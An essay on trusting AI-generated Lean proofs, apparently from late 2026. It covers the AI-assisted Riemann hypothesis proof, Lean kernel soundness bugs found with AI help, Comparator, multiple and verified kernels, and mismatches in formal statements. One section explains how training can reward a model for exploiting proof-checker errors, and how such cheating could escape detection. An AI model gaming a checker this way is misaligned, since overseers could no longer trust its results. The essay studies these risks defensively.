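On 6 October OpenAI released 722 articles claiming new results, many of them with Lean proofs. Its models had spent an average of three hours on each. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), also on Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects to treating the problems in such articles as solved on the day of release. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he won't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

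Friedman borrows an example from the writer David Bessis to show how people convince themselves. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points fails, and so comes to see that two is the maximum. A Lean proof of that fact would be at least as reliable, but a reader could accept it without ever forming the picture.

Relying on a referee is an appeal to authority too, and in some ways a worse one. Readers of a journal usually don't know who the referee was and can't repeat the referee's reading, and Scholze's flawed proof shows that experts can miss errors. Anyone with a computer can repeat a Lean check. Neal McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs that OpenAI released and checked them with his own tools, "not that I understood any of them" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). He didn't have to take OpenAI's word for anything except, perhaps, what the statements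 meant.

A proof checker is more like a scientific instrument than an authority. People trust a thermometer because they know how it works and because other thermometers agree with it, and they can trust a checker's kernel for the same reasons. As Tymoczko said, the evidence is partly physical, since someone has to run a program and report what happened. But multiplying Cole's two factors on a calculator also gives partly physical evidence, and few people would call that an appeal to authority.

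Unlike a kernel, a referee can ask for an explanation. Friedman cites the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. A kernel covers only part of the sceptic's role, by checking very strictly whether each step follows. A referee can also ask why the author needed a lemma, or whether the theorem would still be true without one of its conditions. Friedman is right that a Lean check leaves out this kind of understanding, but that is no reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

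### Explaining the Riemann proof

In August Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and by 21 November they had one. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the Lean community certified the proof within a day, whereas such announcements usually lead to months of work. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

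Alpöge had released no paper with the Lean files. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said a paper would have been an unreadable 250,000 pages long, but later admitted that this figure was a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages. A Chinese news report, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), adds that only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained any comments for human readers.

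Volunteers started by mapping the proof. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of it, while the rest builds the tools for it, including a lot of established mathematics that Mathlib didn't have yet. They also tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything the final theorems didn't use. This would have removed only about 8 per cent, and they never got the trimmed version to compile.

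On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and an ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two if Mathlib is already in place. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the next day that it proves exactly the same five theorems. Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but bases this on Alpöge's joke. The corrected figure would give about 310 pages, which is still rough because compact code packs more into each line.

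Sernau's team also posted a readable edition, with explanations and a guide to the files. It has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact edition. A shorter proof takes less work to check, but a person who wants to learn from it may need the longer version.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide to the proof with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November shows how the last part of the argument works. The Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over the powers of primes (2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and so on). The argument also needs two estimates for Dirichlet characters, repeating functions that number theorists use to sort primes by their remainders. Rubinstein derives both estimates from published theorems.

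The main inequality is harder. Rubinstein reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. The draft works through the simplest case in full, but it doesn't fully prove any of the hypotheses and relies on the Lean development for some of what it needs. So two days after the release, a reader could follow how the inequality leads to the theorem, but not yet why the inequality holds.

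Hundreds of mathematicians who already knew that the theorem was true still wanted it explained. On 1 December they crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected nobody to take an interest in a machine's proof. They were wrong in this case, but this proof was about the most famous open problem in mathematics. Most of OpenAI's 722 articles won't get a 265-page guide or fill a lecture theatre. Tao mentions that a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

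Even a result that anyone can check quickly may need explaining. For example, a short calculation confirms that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture works, but it doesn't show how anyone might have thought of it or what else the idea is good for. In July Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. In his later essay, "digestion" is the stage at which mathematicians make a result part of their own work.

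### Code that somebody has to change

Programmers have a more practical reason to want to understand programs, because they have to change ones other people wrote. Nesterov traces the first assembly languages, and later high-level languages, to this need. Yet he observes that people now mostly talk about a program as something that runs, whether or not anyone understands it.

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the most important product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program. He described a compiler that one team had written and a second team took over to extend. The second team had the code, full documentation and advice from the first, but it kept proposing patches that would have spoiled the design. The first team could see at once how to make the same changes simply.

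A proof can make up for some of this. The Riemann proof is a very large piece of software, and Sernau's team could rewrite it drastically because the five theorems stayed the same and the kernel would reject any mistake. A maintainer can likewise have an agent rewrite a verified program to make it faster without changing what it does, and nobody has to understand either version.

Much maintenance changes what the program is supposed to do. Suppose a new law makes overtime count towards pensions, and a company has a payroll program with a proof that it meets its specification. The word "pay" appears in forty places in that specification. In some of them it should now include overtime, and in others, such as the rule for calculating overtime itself, it should not. The old proof can't show which, because it only shows that the old program met the old specification. An agent could write the new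 program and prove it correct in an afternoon, but first somebody has to know the system well enough to decide what "pay" should mean in each place.

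## Whether a proof checker can be trusted when an AI may exploit its errors

Accepting a proof that nobody understands makes sense only if the kernel that checked it is sound. For years Lean's users had little reason to worry about this, because they wrote proofs to find out whether theorems were true and could only run into a kernel error by accident. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), a post by one of Lean's developers, reports that very few serious errors turned up in that time.

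Training a model on the kernel's results makes it more likely to exploit kernel errors, because the training rewards their use too. Suppose a model can find valid proofs for 200 of the 1,000 theorems in its training set. A good new technique might add 20. An error that lets it prove a contradiction adds all the other 800, because every statement follows from a contradiction. If the model finds the error even once, perhaps by luck, training will favour exploiting it over finding valid proofs, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

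Developers can check whether a model is exploiting an error in the proof checker by including statements they know to be false among those it is asked to prove. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the model has found an error. But this only catches a model that uses the error often, and a model that used it for a single difficult lemma could easily go unnoticed.

The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks for "honest" and "malicious" proofs. Malicious proofs are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category as a precaution. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, and he dismisses the apparent exceptions as publicity stunts. The evidence that AI systems can find such bugs when asked is much stronger.

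### The errors of 2026

In March 2026 a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Until then, people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq.

Lean's clean record lasted four months. On 22 July its developers fixed a kernel error that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody had found an exception.

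Kumar's file had no gaps and Lean accepted it, but the proof was invalid because it relied on a kernel error. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the error. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). He stresses that the kernel had left out a check that Lean's logic requires, and that the logic itself was not at fault.

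Daniel Selsam at OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for errors with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes for 10 August, lists five soundness errors, including the two from July, and one more possible case. On 14 September, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the developers closed three more routes to a false proof, which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models. These brought the total to eight soundness errors in under eight weeks. Two of the three were in the kernel, and one was in the runtime, the software that supports compiled Lean programs as they run.

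These errors cast little doubt on proofs that people had already written in good faith, since triggering them generally required deliberately constructed input. The search in March found no errors in Lean's kernel, but stronger models found several there in the summer. A search may therefore find no errors because the kernel has none or because the searcher wasn't good enough.

### Comparator

A Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean compiles it. Users write their own tactics this way, but a hostile file could use this code to interfere with Lean or the rest of the computer. If such a file compiles without an error message, that alone is weak evidence that its theorem is true.

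Lean's developers built a tool for this situation to support the AIMO contests, in which AI systems solve mathematical problems. Lean's *Comparator* works with two files. The user writes a challenge, which contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover supplies a solution, which repeats the statement and adds a real proof. Comparator then takes these steps:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox that limits what the file's code can change.
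2. It exports each result as data, a plain list of definitions, statements and proof terms.
3. It confirms that the theorem's statement, and everything the statement depends on, is the same in both exports.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms the user has allowed.
5. It runs the exported solution through the kernel.

Step 3 matters because a prover could change what a theorem means without changing its wording. Suppose the challenge is to prove that there are infinitely many primes. If the solution redefined "prime" so that every number was prime, the theorem would look the same but take one line to prove. Comparator would find that the definition differs from the one in the challenge and reject the solution.

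The export gives a different kind of protection, because a checker can read it without running any of the prover's code. The error that Hulin found needed hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect people who used Comparator. Of the five soundness errors in the August release notes, three were harmless to Comparator for similar reasons. The export didn't stop the other two, including the one behind the Collatz disproof, because those errors were in how the kernel itself checked the proof.

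The user of Comparator has to trust the kernel, the sandbox, and the files that the challenge imports. The user must also not have compiled the prover's files beforehand, because code in those files could have altered the challenge.

Comparator can also accept a proof that doesn't settle the question. Some challenges leave a value for the prover to fill in, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The developers point out that a solution could fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" itself. It would then be easy to prove that the hypothesis is true exactly when the value is true, and Comparator would accept the proof. A person therefore has to check the value as well.

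### Several kernels

An error in the official kernel does less harm if another kernel also has to accept the proof. Comparator can also run nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. De Moura notes that nanoda caught all the mistakes that OpenAI's system had found in the official kernel by the start of August.

It did not catch the Collatz disproof. Kumar's file also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, which had a separate error. Jeremy Chen had already reported that error, and the current version of nanoda no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore urges anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to keep nanoda up to date.

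The episode shows why the usual calculation for backup systems is misleading here. If two kernels each accept one faulty proof in a million, and their errors are independent, only one faulty proof in a trillion gets past both. But these figures, like those for a single kernel, apply only to proofs that are faulty by accident. A producer that is looking for errors can try to build one proof that uses an error in each kernel, and it can succeed if both kernels have errors that it can find and combine. If the chance of such an error is one in ten for each kernel, the chance that both have one is about one in 100. The second kernel still reduces the risk, but by a factor of ten instead of a million.

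Even this assumes that the errors are independent, and often they aren't. Programmers copy each other's code. The kernel lean4lean had the same error as the official kernel in July because that part was translated from the official code. Programmers working separately can also make the same mistake in a difficult part. One of the errors from September was in both the official kernel and nanoda, although lean4lean probably didn't have it. Kernels may also depend on the same software, such as a compiler or a library for arithmetic with large numbers.

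Lean's Kernel Arena shows how common shared errors are. It runs 36 checkers, written in languages from C++ to COBOL, on a set of valid and invalid proofs. In late November, nine of the 36 still accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, and six of those nine accepted the same one. Each of the six wrongly accepted between two and six proofs. If these errors had fallen at random among the 97 proofs, the chance of all six sharing one would have been about one in six million. Judging by their names, the six include two pairs of closely related programs, but if each pair is counted once, the chance is still only about one in 19,000. Some parts of Lean's logic are easier to get wrong than others. None of the nine was among the checkers people later relied on for the Riemann proof.

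Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, doubts that a second kernel is worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got through a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car in case the first one breaks down. In the case of the Collatz disproof, the second checker failed too. He doesn't claim that Isabelle is free of errors, and people have found soundness bugs in it too.

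Paulson was writing on 30 July, and the errors that nanoda caught soon afterwards partly answer him, though people had found them by searching, not because nanoda had flagged somebody's theorem. There is also a stronger reason to keep the whole proof when it comes from an untrusted source, which is that people can recheck it with software written after the proof.

Paulson also complains that Lean's kernel does too much. He prefers a kernel with very few rules, from which everything else follows by proof. The summer's events support him, since several of the errors were in the kernel's built-in treatment of *inductive types*, which are recursive definitions of things like lists and trees. In August Breitner published a tool that constructs any such type from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves as it should. In September this tool caught both false proofs that an OpenAI agent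 had built from one of the new kernel errors. Lean's developers are now simplifying the official kernel and working on smaller ones.

### Checkers with a proof of soundness

Adding kernels makes it harder to get a false proof accepted, but only a proof that the checker is sound can show that no false proof will be. The effort to prove this for Lean started with lean4lean, a checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it in Lean. The work led him to a soundness error before the proof was complete. De Moura thinks verifying the part of lean4lean that deals with inductive types would have exposed the Collatz error too.

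That proof was still unfinished in July, so Breitner looked for a quicker way. He and Claude began with a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It would have produced a separate certificate for every proof, much as a sorting program can certify every list it sorts. This checker could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical.

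Its successor, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers everything it could ever accept. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets Lean in set theory, where every type becomes a set and every object of that type becomes a member of the set. Since statements are types in Lean and proofs are their objects, a true statement becomes a set with one member and a false statement becomes the empty set. Everything con-leche accepts has such an interpretation, so an accepted proof of a false statement would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members.

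Con-leche is also fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

One objection is that the argument is circular, because the official Lean kernel, which people had stopped trusting, checked con-leche's proof. But an error in the kernel would matter only if the proof happened to depend on that error, and other kernels can recheck the proof. One of the Kernel Arena's test files appears to be an export of con-leche's development, and more than 20 other checkers accept it.

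Some assumptions can't be removed this way. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system as strong as Lean's can prove its own consistency. Con-leche's proof therefore assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. The proof is also about con-leche's source code, so an error in Lean's compiler or runtime could make the running program behave differently.

To guard against such an error, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The translation, con-ron, runs without Lean's compiler or runtime. If an error in either made con-leche accept a bad proof, con-ron would very probably reject it, because the Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same error.

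Since October, Lean has included nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all four, along with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects certain kinds of memory corruption rather than risk returning a wrong answer.

### Checking the Riemann proof

Five weeks later Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof. By then people had an agreed list of things to check. On 12 November, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof on his blog, Xena. He had noticed two opposite reactions to the theorems that OpenAI released in October. Some people thought that any paper with Lean code must be correct. Others thought that the code meant very little, since Lean had had a soundness bug and AI systems look for ways to cheat. Buzzard thought the truth was in between and depended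 on these questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write one. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes the negative even numbers, where the function has well-known zeros, and s = 1, where it has no ordinary value.

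Checking whether code compiles is harder when there are millions of lines of it. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he wouldn't vouch for the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Riemann proof was even longer, with 17 million lines in 175,187 modules. Sutherland, at MIT, compiled all the modules without an error on the day of the release. He also compared 8,700 compiled files from Mathlib and the libraries it depends on with the official copies. They matched byte for byte, which ruled out the use of a doctored library.

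Dozens of other people also compiled the code, and all got the same export. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a build in a sandbox with no network connection reproduced it too. If one person's computer had been faulty or compromised, its export would probably have differed from the others.

To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file that imported only Mathlib and stated the hypothesis. Comparator and a similar tool in con-leche each compared this statement with the one the code proved, and both showed that the two matched. Con-leche's tool also confirmed four other theorems, one of which extends the hypothesis to all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function.

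That left the validity of the proof itself. Sutherland's log gives the times at which the main checks finished on 20 November:

| Time (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compiling every module | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Official kernel, module by module | All accepted |
| 19:05 | nanoda on the 61.6 GB export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s, on 80 threads |
| 21:19 | con-leche on the same export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s, on 64 threads |
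| About 21:55 | lean4lean, module by module | All accepted |

The five theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Five modules at first exceeded lean4lean's step limit, but passed when Sutherland raised it. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean refused to process the proof, rather than rejecting it, because they didn't support one kind of definition it used. The newer version of con-leche in the table did support it. Con-ron had also accepted the proof by the next day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities declared that all four of Buzzard's conditions were met.

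The official kernel was slower because it uses a single thread, and a run that takes nanoda 28 minutes on 80 threads could take up to 37 hours on one. The communities' statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But Maier reports that the kernel's run on the full export and the last stage of Comparator were both still going the next morning, and that Buzzard was waiting for Comparator to finish. The official kernel had by then accepted every module separately, so the unfinished run was a second check by the same kernel.

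The structure of the proof is also evidence that it doesn't exploit an error in the checker. Anyone who can prove a contradiction can derive the Riemann hypothesis from it in a line or two, without using the rest of the mathematics. But the final theorems depend on about 92 per cent of this proof. A very careful cheat could have created those dependencies deliberately, but would still have needed all the kernels to accept the proof.

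Much larger proofs may be difficult to check in the same way. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. If exports grow in proportion, a billion lines would need a file of about 3.6 terabytes. De Moura says the current method for external kernels doesn't scale to such sizes, and that Lean's developers are working on more compact exports and ways to recheck only what has changed.

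### What was left to trust

After these checks, nobody had to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or the 17 million lines. A reader still had to trust that Mathlib's short statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that at least one of the kernels had worked correctly on a sound computer, and that Lean's logic is consistent.

The kernels were less independent than they might seem, because Claude was involved at several points. It helped find the proof and wrote both con-leche and its soundness proof, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Someone who suspected Claude of cheating could get other evidence from nanoda, the official kernel and the many people who had compiled the code themselves. Sutherland also published the export with instructions for checking it, so a sceptic whose computer had about 100 gigabytes of memory could repeat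 the work with their own checker.

Lean's logic is closely related to ZFC, the set theory that mathematicians normally use. It was already known to be consistent exactly when ZFC remains consistent after one adds infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual operations of set theory can't reach them from anything smaller. Set theorists have worked with these cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) go further and prove that Lean and this extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

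A consistent system can still prove some false statements, but not one like the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is equivalent to *Robin's inequality*, which says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than

e^γ × n × ln(ln n),

where γ is a constant of about 0.577 and ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 10,080 the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, some number would exceed its limit, and a long enough calculation would prove this in Lean. Lean could then prove both the inequality and its opposite, which is impossible if its logic is consistent.

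Robin's inequality is also easier to inspect than a statement about the zeta function, because it uses only divisors, logarithms and one constant. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing Lean proof of the link between the two statements, and according to Maier the combined result had passed a full run of Comparator by 22 November. Someone who isn't sure about Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can therefore read the inequality instead.

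## Whether the formal theorem says what is claimed for it

Kevin Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fails when a, b and c are all 0, is a fairly harmless mistake. Xena says that any mathematician who knows Lean would notice it in the two lines of code. Even if everyone missed it, nobody could prove the statement, and an agent that tried would probably find the counterexample.

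A wrong statement is more dangerous when it is true. Suppose someone rules out the zeros but makes a mistake about the exponent:

```
∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
    ∃ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 ∧ a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The sign `∃` means "there is". Fermat's theorem states that the two sides differ for every n from 3 upwards, but the formal statement requires only that they differ for at least one. This is easy to prove. If c is no larger than a or no larger than b, the left side is always bigger. If c is larger than both, c^n eventually exceeds a^n + b^n. Lean and every other kernel would accept the proof.

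A kernel checks whether a proof proves a formal statement. It can't check whether that statement matches what the author meant, because it has no record of the author's meaning. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give the example of an AI system that is asked to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true, and Lean accepts proofs of both. Comparator can confirm that a proof matches the statement in the user's file, but the user still has to make sure that statement is the right one.

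### How much there is to read

Mathlib's vetted definition of the Riemann hypothesis is a single sentence of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the definition's conditions one at a time. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because the zeta function is 0 at −2.

The formal statement also makes an exception for s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value at every point, so Mathlib's construction produces one there, which comes partly from Lean setting 1/0 to 0. When David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it didn't exclude s = 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unconnected with primes. The value is about −0.977, so the versions with and without the exception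 are equivalent, and Lean can prove this.

Levent Alpöge's release also contains three statements of its own about Dirichlet L-functions, so readers couldn't rely on Mathlib's vetting for those. Two of them say that every zero with a real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. If they had allowed a real part of exactly 0, both would have been false. One L-function, for example, is the zeta function's sum restricted to odd numbers, 1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + …, which equals

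(1 − 2^(−s)) × ζ(s).

The first factor is 0 at every whole-number multiple of 2πi / ln 2, which is about 9.06i. All these points have real part 0.

A formal statement can change meaning when the library it relies on changes, even if its text stays the same. The compact edition of the proof has a statement file byte-for-byte identical to the original's, but uses a later version of Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, Andrew Sutherland found that the top-level definitions agreed but some lower-level ones did not, and he noted that nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent.

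Other theorems need far more reading, because Mathlib doesn't yet have the definitions they use. Xena gives two examples from the autumn of 2026, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Somebody has stated the Hodge conjecture in Lean for Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures.

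| Statement | Lines to read beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | None |
| Alpöge's three statements on Dirichlet L-functions | 9 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 |

Axiom's AI system proved the classification using an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. They include those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to none of the regular families. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

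According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on the list. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The proof therefore rules out most mistakes of this kind. It doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because a list with extra groups still contains all the right ones. In the extreme case, a definition that included every simple group would make the theorem trivial.

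For the Hodge conjecture there is no proof to provide such evidence, so for now people have to rely on reading the definitions.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's release of 6 October made this a large-scale practical problem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 open problems in the 722 papers. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

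Some formal statements are easy to check. One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This was a remarkable result until Alpöge's proof superseded it six weeks later. The paper's formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for cheating.

In November Xena reported that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that for around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised formalisations of "many of the proofs" and more to follow, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published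 what it had while some formalisations were incomplete.

The same post gives the share of papers with Lean code as around 45 per cent, or about 325 papers rather than 290. The figures may count different things. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, groups the papers into families and marks which families have a formalisation, so one formal theorem can go with several papers. The figures may also come from different dates, since OpenAI planned to add more Lean code. The 38 make up 12 or 13 per cent of the total, whichever figure is right, so a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem of every paper with Lean code would be wrong about one time in eight.

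OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the formalised papers are more reliable. Even if Lean made no difference, three withdrawn papers would all be unformalised about one time in five by chance. The withdrawals also weren't independent, because the same sign error led to all three.

### Two kinds of autoformalisation

*Autoformalisation* means using an AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks with this name. In one, people have already agreed on the formal statement, and the AI uses a written proof as a guide to find any Lean proof of it. In the other, the AI has to translate the whole text faithfully, including the definitions, intermediate results and reasoning. Lean can check whether the AI has found a proof, but not whether its translation is faithful.

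To show the difference, they gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The bad proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean has verified the theorem, but the submitted argument is still wrong.

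Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always translate faithfully. Their proof uses a textbook author who lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x_k, where k is at least 9. The author picks one of them, p, and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

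The equation is trivial, but it makes sense only if N exists. To find out whether N exists, one could take each n in turn and search for a solution. The search ends if there is a solution and otherwise goes on for ever. Suppose a device could tell in advance whether any such search would end, and so solve the *halting problem*, which no ordinary computer can do. It would settle each value of n, but if every n had a solution, one would have to keep trying new values for ever.

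No better method exists. For any computer program, some polynomial on the list has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. N therefore exists exactly when the program fails to stop on at least one input, and logicians have long known that even someone with the device cannot decide this for every program. Variants of the example can be made harder without limit.

The problem is easy to overlook because Lean gives every expression a value. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so N doesn't exist. But the Lean function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gives N = 0 and r = 1, and the equation becomes 4 = 4, which Lean accepts.

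The theorem rules out a translator that always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. It applies to people who work by fixed rules as much as to AI. It doesn't rule out a translator that can say "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a reliable translator would have to say this in many cases. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular statement. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement in arithmetic is true, but mathematicians regularly prove particular ones. A careful reader of the textbook would ask its author to show that N exists.

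The practical evidence is more worrying than the theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. For one book, Meta had reported that 56 per cent of the target statements were formalised, but the user who checked it couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another user said that the algebraic geometry part had succeeded only on results already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems. The quotations come from critics and cover only some of the books, but they suggest that a model can miss the same mistakes when it reviews a translation as when it writes one.

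Bastounis and colleagues warn that one badly translated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything built on it. This is too strong, because theorems about a wrong definition are still true of whatever the definition describes, though they may be useless to people who think they are about something else. A widely used definition is also less likely to stay wrong for long, because people keep trying to prove familiar facts about it.

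### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The paper's main example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version in September, and Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean version differs from the written proof.

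The first is a lemma about solving an equation for functions on a *torus*, a surface like that of a doughnut. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the written proof needs m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean proof needs m + 5. Both treat a function as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. If the input has d derivatives, its wave for k shrinks at least as fast as |k|^(−d). Solving the equation can enlarge the wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by up to |k|^m. What remains shrinks like

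|k|^(m + 1 − d).

With d = m + 4 the exponent is −3, and with d = m + 5 it is −4. The sum over all pairs of whole numbers is finite if the exponent is below −2, so both arguments work. The written proof has the better bound, but the functions are smooth (they have derivatives of every order), so the Lean proof still reaches the final theorem with the weaker bound.

The second mismatch is in the proof that two solutions must be the same. The written proof bounds the effect of pressure using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space. The Lean proof gets this bound by a different argument, which doesn't use a published result that the written proof cites.

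None of this shows an error in the written proof. In Nathan Reed's 2026 news report for El-Balad, Hansen says, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong," and adds that they aren't calling it correct either. Reed writes that OpenAI presents the two proofs as identical. But OpenAI describes its repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, more narrowly, as containing formalisations of the papers' "results", which a formal proof can establish by any valid route.

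OpenAI and Lean's developers don't seem to have published a reply, though Buzzard's four questions, posted a month later, come close to one. He asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem in ordinary language, but not whether the two proofs match. Checking the statement is enough if one only wants to know that the equations can break down, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct.

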